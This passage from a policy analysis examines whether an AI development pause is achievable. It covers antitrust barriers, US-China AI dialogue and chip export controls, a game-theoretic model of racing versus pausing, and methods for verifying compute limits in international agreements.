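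The government could remove the antitrust obstacle. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and by early October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an exemption and new regulations at the same time, because both could protect them from competitors. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that he was giving his personal opinion and that he said President Trump would set AI policy. Some lawmakers and smaller companies shared his concern, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push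 for Antitrust Waiver*. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether a joint slowdown needed special protection.

Official guidance would be easier to get than an exemption. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could state that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason, as Lawfare suggested earlier in 2026. Felstead wants any new guidance to specify when the rule of reason would also apply to a pause. Such guidance would reassure companies about federal enforcement, but state attorneys general could still sue.

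Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution. If Congress required companies to stop development once their models crossed a stated capability threshold, the companies would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with each other, and most of the antitrust problem would disappear. Antitrust law is therefore an obstacle to a pause that companies arrange among themselves, but not to one the government imposes. Felstead thinks Congress is unlikely to pass such a law soon. A law that applied only in the United States would also leave American companies exposed to competition from Chinese developers, just as a company that stops alone is exposed to competition from its rivals.

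## Rivalry and talks between the United States and China

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has publicly proposed a limit on AI development. In September 2026 they agreed to hold talks on the risks of AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but both kept trying to build more capable systems. In November the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips. A global pause would need both governments to take part, and the experts in the Council on Foreign Relations survey thought a deal between them was the most likely route to a binding framework.

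### The argument from rivalry

The argument that rivalry rules out a pause has three steps:

1. Each government believes that a lead in AI brings military and economic power.
2. Neither can be sure that the other has really stopped.
3. Each therefore prefers to continue. If China carries on, the United States has to carry on to avoid falling behind, and if China stops, carrying on gives the United States a bigger lead. The same reasoning applies to China.

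Both governments have said they want to lead in AI. President Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", TechRadar reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in November that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American labs to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's government said in 2017 that it wanted the country to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. China's army hopes to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

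The second step is also sound for now, because the two governments have no agreed way to check on each other's AI development. The US Treasury's view that "the Chinese won't pause" goes further by predicting how China would respond to an offer. There is no public sign that Washington has made such an offer.

The third step also assumes that each government fears falling behind more than it fears the technology. A government that expected the next generation of AI to escape everyone's control would gain nothing by building it first. Formal models of the race differ mainly in when that assumption holds.

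Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead in AI gives him more leeway to approve talks. But Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations points out that China is still close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes talks harder.

How far China trails the United States in AI depends on the measure. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that give the United States about five times as much AI computing power as China. If only the United States stopped adding capacity and China doubled its own every year (a rate made up for illustration), China would catch up in log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 years. By this measure, the United States could pause briefly on its own without falling behind. But a country can build strong models with less computing power, so the US lead in capability may be much shorter.

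### What the American government has said

Trump rejected the company leaders' calls for a slowdown within days, arguing that it would let China catch up. The United States was "leading China on AI", he said, "and, frankly, I want to keep it that way". At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. He called the technology "almost completely good" but added that "we have to watch it".

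That same week, Fox News reported that Trump had said he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The two statements are consistent if he meant that each country should write its own rules, but he may have been telling different audiences different things.

Trump's administration has mostly relied on voluntary measures, with the June directive against Anthropic as the main exception. Ten days before that directive, he signed an executive order under which developers can choose to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before its release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing.

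On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI). The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, according to NDTV Profit. Internal controls and audits don't by themselves limit how capable a model may be or how fast companies may improve it, but outside auditors could one day help convince another government that American companies were keeping to such a limit.

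### What the Chinese government has said

Beijing dismissed the September calls for a slowdown as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook". Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Amodei's essay, the best known of these calls, had warned that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Guo rejected that portrayal of China at least as clearly as he rejected slower development, so his remarks leave open how Beijing would respond to a proposal that treated the two countries equally.

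Two months earlier, Xi Jinping had sounded much more worried about AI. In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, he said that because AI was advancing so quickly, countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, within a global framework based on consensus.

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes the speech alongside Chinese statements going back to 2023. MIRI's researchers have drafted an agreement to limit AI training, so it had reason to pick the most encouraging quotations. Yet none of the official statements it quotes proposes slowing development. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang came closest in January 2025, when he warned against letting "reckless competition among countries" continue. In 2023,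 China's ambassador to the United Nations wanted humanity to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", but being able to stop a dangerous system is different from agreeing not to build one. One of the scientists MIRI quotes, Yi Zeng, signed the 2023 open letter.

China also wants more than safety from global governance. At the July conference, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and expects to host in Shanghai. Tanner and colleagues see this as part of China's ambition to build alternative institutions. Xi could want China to write the rules and still sincerely fear losing control of AI.

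### Chip controls and trust

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. In November 2026 the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could buy with a licence was the H200, which is not Nvidia's most advanced.

On 16 November, the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips in other countries' data centres. Exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures.

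These controls make it harder for Beijing to believe that a joint pause would be about safety. A pause that froze computing power at present levels would leave the United States with five times as much as China, which is roughly what the controls are meant to achieve. Mint reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the American side in the AI dialogue, so Chinese negotiators are discussing shared risks with an official whose department is working to keep China behind.

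The US government also has reasons for distrust. It introduced the rule because Chinese companies could rent computing power abroad that they were not allowed to buy. It was also investigating possible chip smuggling, in a case linked to the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive. Officials who believe Chinese companies evade chip rules will expect them to evade a pause too.

The controls could in principle help bring about a pause, since a government that can withhold chips can offer access to them in exchange for an agreement. In the 2023 Metaculus workshop's scenario, China joined a treaty to keep its access to chips. But Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while they tried to build their own supply. He thought they were "probably many years behind". If he is right, the United States still has this leverage, but it will shrink as Chinese chips improve.

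### The September agreement

The first official AI dialogue of Trump's second term took place within trade negotiations. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had discussed AI during their eighth round of economic talks, in New York (Wallstreetcn, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). Xi then met Trump in Washington. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand.

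The White House described the results on 25 September, and the Chinese government did so a day later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical. Each announces a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", a further exchange in or by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. But the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue".

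The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, and said only that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*).

Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, while the White House now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. This difference could cause trouble in a treaty, because a promise not to build superintelligence could cover either every new chatbot or only systems that nobody has yet built.

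### What came of the November exchange

Both sides said what they wanted to discuss next. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two governments to compare ways to test advanced models before release and to keep human judgement in command (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

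The Chinese agenda appeared on Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, in an article that Wallstreetcn republished as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It listed three topics:

- a shared way of classifying risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control
- rules on which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't
- a place for AI governance in wider exchanges, with a full role for China and a hearing for more countries

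Neither the American nor the Chinese list includes a limit on development. The closest American item is testing before release, which Amodei ranked as the second-easiest agreement, and Bessent spoke only of exchanging practices. The closest Chinese item, the idea of consequences for failing to report an incident, would at least create an obligation. A speed limit on self-improving systems would go well beyond both, and a halt would go further still.

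Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi said the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). A day later, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

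Trump and Xi's new understanding on military AI goes further than a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the control of nuclear weapons. But VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the new understanding. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It also concerns the use of AI rather than its development, so an army could keep a human in every decision while its country's companies trained ever more capable models.

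The formal dialogue was due to follow on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Neither government appears to have published any results. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, published by the Chinese outlet Caixin, that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. His proposal suggests that even binding duties short of a pause were not yet on the agenda.

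### How specialists judge the relationship

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed 79 former US officials and China experts between 1 and 18 December 2025 (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026, *Surveying the Experts*). None of the 17 main questions was about AI, but several were about the trust that an AI agreement would need.

| Question | Answers |
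|---|---|
| Will the two sides keep the commitments they made at Busan, South Korea, in late 2025? | Both will keep some and fall short on others: just over half. Neither will: 34%. Only the United States will: 13%. Both will keep all: 3%. |
| Are relations more stable than a year ago? | Disagree: 57%. Agree: 26%. Neither: 18%. |
| How will relations change in 2026? | More cooperative, more antagonistic and about the same: roughly a third each. |
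| How has the risk of a US–China war over Taiwan in the next three years changed? | Higher: 41%. No change: 35%. Lower: 24%. |

The first answer matters most for a pause. At Busan the two sides agreed to lower tariffs, suspend some export controls and resume Chinese purchases of American farm goods. Outsiders can check most of these promises using customs records, yet almost none of the experts expected both governments to keep them all. They had in mind an earlier trade deal, under which China bought only 58% of the American exports it had promised to buy. They would presumably be even more doubtful about a promise to stop training AI models, which is much harder to check.

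The survey has two limitations. All the respondents were experts in the United States, so it shows only one side's view of whether the other can be trusted. It also predates a year in which the two countries' leaders met three times, reduced some tariffs and extended their trade truce to January 2027. The one-third of respondents who expected more cooperation seem to have been right about trade, though the chip dispute got worse.

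### Managing incidents or starting arms control

Many experts see the talks as a way to manage accidents without affecting the AI race. Those who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the governments to discuss comprehensive AI governance. McGuire thought the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. Chan told the news agency AFP that he thought an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely" any time soon (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). Bessent's statement that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" also supports this view.

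The channel is unfinished, even as a way of managing accidents. The governments have not published a definition of an incident or said who will answer when the other side calls. Chan expects them to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The channel might also fail when the two countries need it most. China suspended a military hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two sides agreed to restore it in November 2023 but used it little afterwards, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

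On a more hopeful reading, arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union began with similar steps. The two governments set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August. In 1972 they agreed to the first limits on their long-range missiles. If AI followed the same timetable, the first limits on development would come in 2035, nine years after the September summit.

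The order of events doesn't show that the hotline led to the treaties. Negotiations on a test ban had started in 1958, and fear after the Cuban crisis could explain both the hotline and the treaty. The 2026 incidents frightened people in the industry, but nothing suggests they brought the two governments anywhere near war.

A better argument for the hopeful reading doesn't rely on the analogy. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and probably assign technical staff to the work. A verified pause would also need all of this, because a government can't promise another that its labs have stopped if it doesn't know what they are doing.

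For now, the evidence fits the first reading better. The hopeful reading is about what the channel might make possible later, so it gives little reason to expect a pause within the next few years.

### Open-weight models and other countries

A deal between Washington and Beijing would leave existing open-weight models in circulation. Some developers, including many in China, release these models' trained parameters for anyone to download. Governments could stop companies from training more capable versions, but they couldn't recall the copies already downloaded, and other developers could build on them. This would matter more the longer a pause lasted, because chips and training methods would keep improving unless the pause covered them too.

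Few other countries have enough computing power to take the lead quickly, but some host data centres that American or Chinese companies use. If Malaysia or Brazil did not cooperate with a pause, a company could move its training runs there, much as Chinese companies rented chips abroad before the November rule.

Few governments seem to be pressing the two powers to slow down, and many are instead joining one side's projects. By the summer of 2026, Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals, had 24 signatories, including the European Union. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. Before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance that July, the United Nations asked participants about their priorities. Governments were the only group whose top priority was building up countries' capacity to use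 AI, while most other groups put safety first.

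## When a moratorium would serve a country's own interest

People who argue that rivalry rules out a pause assume that each government fears a rival's victory more than losing control of AI. In a preprint from May 2026, Roussel and colleagues used game theory to work out how strong the fear of losing control would have to be for a moratorium to serve each country's own interest. They found that a moratorium can be stable between two entirely selfish states. But across a wide range of levels of fear, a race is stable too, and the outcome depends on what each government believes about the other.

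Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is proven safe. The paper has not been peer reviewed, but its appendix gives the full model, so readers can check the result.

### Players, choices and payoffs

In the model, two states compete to build artificial superintelligence. Each chooses once, either to race or to pause. A state's payoff depends on who wins and whether the winner keeps control:

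- If it wins safely, it gets 1.
- If its rival wins safely, it gets 1 − *W*. *W* is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
- If the winner loses control of its system, both states get −*C*. *C* is the cost of losing control and can be much larger than 1, because extinction could be far worse than victory is good.

Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers, while a state that wins after pausing always keeps it. Racing also makes a state more likely to win. How much it helps depends on the gap in capability between the two states and on technological uncertainty, since racing helps less when the path to advanced AI is unclear.

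In the model, if both states pause, one of them still wins and builds superintelligence safely. "Pause" therefore means a delay for the sake of safety, and the model offers less support for a halt with no planned end.

### The cost at which stopping pays

The simplest case has two equally capable states and a winner who takes everything (*W* = 1). Call the risk from racing *r*, which is 0.15, and the chance that a racing state beats a pausing one *q*. With technological uncertainty σ at 0.1, the lower of the two levels in the paper's charts, the formula gives:

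*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*r*/σ)) ≈ 0.82

Suppose the rival pauses. A state that also pauses has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. A state that races wins with probability *q*, but may then lose control. Pausing is the better choice when:

0.5 ≥ *q* × [(1 − *r*) − *rC*], so *C* ≥ [1 − *r* − 1/(2*q*)] / *r* ≈ 1.6

Now suppose the rival races. A state that pauses has only an 18% chance of winning, and it still suffers if the rival wins and loses control. Pausing is the better choice when:

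(1 − *q*) − *qrC* ≥ (1 − *r*)/2 − *rC*, so *C* ≥ [(1 − *r*)/2 − (1 − *q*)] / [(1 − *q*) × *r*] ≈ 8.9

The second threshold is much higher because a state that pauses alone removes only the danger it would have created itself. Whatever its rival does, each state should race below 1.6 and pause above 8.9. Between the two thresholds, each should make the same choice as its rival.

The table shows the payoffs at three costs, which are illustrative and not estimates of the real cost.

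| | *C* = 1 | *C* = 5 | *C* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 each | 0.50 each | 0.50 each |
| Only one races | Racer 0.57, other 0.06 | Racer 0.08, other −0.43 | Racer −0.78, other −1.29 |
| Both race | 0.28 each | −0.33 each | −1.38 each |
| Stable outcome | Both race | Both pause, or both race | Both pause |

An outcome is stable if neither state can do better by changing only its own choice. At a cost of 1, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, and only mutual racing is stable. At 12, a state does better by pausing even if its rival races. At 5, each state does best by making the same choice it expects its rival to make, so mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable.

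*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the real race resembles this middle case, which it calls a trust dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) takes a less definite position. In its model, countries tend to speed up when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks. When the risks are greater, cooperation becomes more stable, though countries may still race. The main disagreement is about how large the risks are compared with the benefits of being first.

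Besides fear, a smaller advantage for the winner or greater technological uncertainty can also make a pause stable. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the two thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9, so a credible promise to share the benefits of AI could help. Doubling technological uncertainty lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2.

A large gap between the states makes it harder to persuade the trailing one to pause. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. At costs between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the other state races, because racing is its only real chance of winning. Both pause only when the cost is above 3.6. By this reasoning, American chip controls that hold China back could make a pause easier for Washington to accept and harder for Beijing.

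### What governments believe about the cost and each other

Governments can act only on the cost they perceive. If the true cost is 12 but both governments believe it is 1, both will race, and each can expect a payoff of −1.38.

They may also disagree about the risk. If a government thinks racing carries a 5% risk of losing control but expects the same gain in speed, the thresholds rise from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 6.8 and 32. This example departs from the paper's formula, which ties speed to risk. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, has sliders that let readers enter their own estimates of the danger.

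How likely each government thinks its rival is to pause matters just as much. At a cost of 5, a government should pause if it sees at least a 20% chance that its rival will pause too, but at a cost of 2 that chance must be at least 79%.

One unconvinced government can keep both countries racing. If China put the cost at 1 and the United States put it at 5, China would race whatever the United States did, and the United States would race in response. If the American estimate rose to 12, the United States would pause alone and China would probably win. Both would also race if each put the cost at 5 but wrongly thought the other put it at 1. Abraham and colleagues therefore expect racing to continue until countries can coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each knows the other sees the danger too.

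Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, citing the 2023 open letter, opinion polls, President Biden's executive order on AI and the international network of AI safety institutes. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The evidence also shows concern about AI but not how governments weigh that concern against the value of winning, which the model requires. Roussel and colleagues conclude only that the conditions for a moratorium "may be closer than commonly assumed".

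Even at a perceived cost of 5, both governments would try to lead if neither trusted the other to stop. Their current efforts to lead therefore don't show that they consider the danger small.

### Leaders, other players and a third option

In the model, each country is a single decision-maker, but a president who faces an election may gain from racing even if the country doesn't. Suppose the harm to the country is 12, but its leader counts only a tenth of it because most of it would come after she leaves office. She will act as if the harm were 1.2, which is low enough to make racing her best choice. Such discounting is less plausible if the catastrophe is extinction within a few years, since she would die too.

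A third state could also undermine a pause between the first two. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding players would narrow the range of conditions in which a moratorium is rational. They also leave out what happens after someone wins, when the loser might still build its own superintelligence and create a second risk of disaster.

The model also leaves out any option between racing and pausing, which matters for the "pacing" that company leaders proposed in September 2026. The authors think that under certain conditions a state might prefer to continue development with more safety work. If so, some governments that would choose a pause over a race might choose a slowdown over both.

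### How inspection changes the calculation

The model has no secret cheating, though a government considering a real agreement would worry about it. A small extension shows why inspection matters. Suppose the cost is 1, so that each state would normally race, and both have agreed to pause. If one cheats and the other notices in time, both go back to racing. With a chance *d* of being noticed, cheating gives the cheat:

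(1 − *d*) × 0.57 + *d* × 0.28

Keeping the agreement gives 0.50, so cheating is the worse choice if *d* is above about 24%. Good inspection could therefore sustain a pause between governments that are not very afraid of AI. This assumes the cheating state gains no head start before inspectors notice. At a cost of 5, neither state would want to cheat on a rival that had stopped, and inspection would mainly reassure each that the other had stopped.

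*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews dozens of ways to check on a country's AI work. It rates a method's feasibility "high" if the method faces no major technical obstacle, "medium" if it needs some innovation that fewer than 200 experts could probably manage in a year, and "low" if it is politically intractable or technically very difficult. It also estimates how long each method would take to design and put into use.

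| Method | What it involves | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Owners report which AI chips they have and where | High | Under 1 year |
| Limits on connections | Chips exchange data quickly only within small groups, too slowly between groups for efficient large-scale training | High | Under 1 year |
| Remote location checks | Servers estimate where a chip is from how fast it responds | High | 2–4 years |
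| Re-running work | Inspectors repeat parts of a declared training run to check that it happened as described | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Inference-only chips | Manufacturers make chips that run existing models but are poor at training | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Secure add-on hardware | A tamper-proof device monitors or restricts a chip | Medium | 2–5 years |

The ratings assume worldwide political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, so they describe what determined governments could do. A "high" rating doesn't mean a high chance of catching a cheat. Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of the ratings. They warn that making inference-only chips that a determined state can't use for training may be extremely difficult, or effectively impossible, which is a serious problem for the October 2026 proposal to make only such chips for about ten years.

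Where the technology isn't ready, governments could give inspectors more access, letting them count chips, install cameras and read the code the chips are running. This could begin sooner, but it would expose commercial and military secrets.

Secret data centres are harder to deal with. A cluster of 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a widely used type of AI chip, needs about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes use. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide such a cluster and, as methods improve, link 20 of them for one large training run. They recommend tracking advanced chips from the factory, because fewer than 20 plants make them.

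That would not account for the chips already in use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI located only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips at specific facilities, though it traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Epoch AI looked for large sites using public information, so intelligence agencies could presumably find more. But satellites may miss sites below about 10 megawatts. As dangerous training requires less computing power, Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding hidden chips to be the first part of enforcement to fail.

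### An agreement designed for distrustful governments

The agreement that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed in November 2025, with the United States and China leading a coalition, would come close to a global pause. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out these rules:

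- The coalition bans training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, and approves and monitors those between 10²² and 10²⁴.
- Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep the chips in a monitored facility.
- Governments ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating easier, and check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.
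- Members put pressure on countries that break the rules or stay outside, beginning with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, they disrupt the dangerous project.

The training limit is lower than what some existing models needed. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much.

A rough calculation shows why the limit on unmonitored chips is so low. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, about 40% of its rated speed, 16 of them would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ calculations, while a hidden cluster of 5,000 would take six days. A run a thousand times larger would take that cluster about 16 years, so small-scale cheating would not quickly produce a model at that scale. However, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. After four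 years at that rate, the cluster could do what once took 81 times as many chips. This is their main reason for restricting research as well as hardware.

They acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful AI capabilities, hurt the industry, risk leaking secrets and end the American lead. Ending the lead also makes the agreement less like the game, in which a leading state that pauses keeps its better chance of winning later. A leader that had to give up its advantage would need to fear loss of control more than the leader in the game does before it agreed.

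Scher and colleagues believe their plan would work technically if governments adopted it now, but acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building, then adding stricter measures as support grows. The plan for the United States and China to report serious AI incidents to each other resembles such a first step, though neither government has presented it as one.

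### How the limits would end

Scher and colleagues would keep the limits, possibly for decades, until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. The conditions they suggest for lifting them include years of success in solving AI alignment problems (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and expert agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence.

In his July 2026 paper, Finke assumes that governments cap the computing power used to train any one model. He notes that this would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would keep improving models. He recommends that the agreement last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. Member governments would have to approve the conditions. If they couldn't agree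 after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

Because an extension would need agreement, a government that wanted the cap to end could refuse both the conditions and the extension. The two-year extension might give negotiators more time, but it wouldn't remove the incentive to refuse. Finke suggests that a smaller group of members could approve the next phase, which would stop a single government from blocking it but might make some governments less willing to join.

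Governments have used the withdrawal clauses in past treaties. The United States withdrew in 2002 from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited missile defences for 30 years, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Finke proposes four months' notice for leaving an AI agreement. About 72% of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites had longer notice periods. A longer period would give the other members more time to respond, but a government that saw a non-member catching up might break the agreement instead of waiting.

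### What inspectors could count

The case for comparing AI with nuclear weapons is that both require scarce physical inputs. Building a bomb takes enriched uranium or plutonium, and training a frontier model currently takes thousands of specialised chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips, and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need. Inspectors could watch these few suppliers and follow each new chip to a registered data centre.

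Arms control also offers precedents for intrusive checks. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed inspectors to monitor what passed through the gates of certain missile plants, and Scher and Thiergart propose similar controls for data centres. Finke argues that governments accepted unprecedented international nuclear inspections because they strongly believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. If leaders came to fear AI as much, they might accept inspectors in data centres too.

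But chips are harder to police than missiles or nuclear material. They emit no distinctive radiation, and from a distance they look like other computers. A missile has an obvious purpose, but the same AI chip can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a new model in the afternoon, so inspectors would have to monitor what chips do as well as where they are. They would also have to protect trained models, which, unlike plutonium, can be stolen by copying.

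A missed violation could also matter more than it did in the Cold War. A few hidden warheads would not have let either superpower escape retaliation, so inspectors could tolerate some error. But if the first country to build superintelligence gained a decisive advantage, a single hidden project could defeat the whole agreement. This argument is weaker if that advantage is small or if a secret project would need hundreds of thousands of chips.

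The Biological Weapons Convention may be a closer comparison, because laboratories can use much of the same equipment for medicine and for weapons. The convention has no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and secretly built a vast weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Inspectors enforcing an AI moratorium could at least track specialised, advanced chips, as long as frontier training still depended on large numbers of them.
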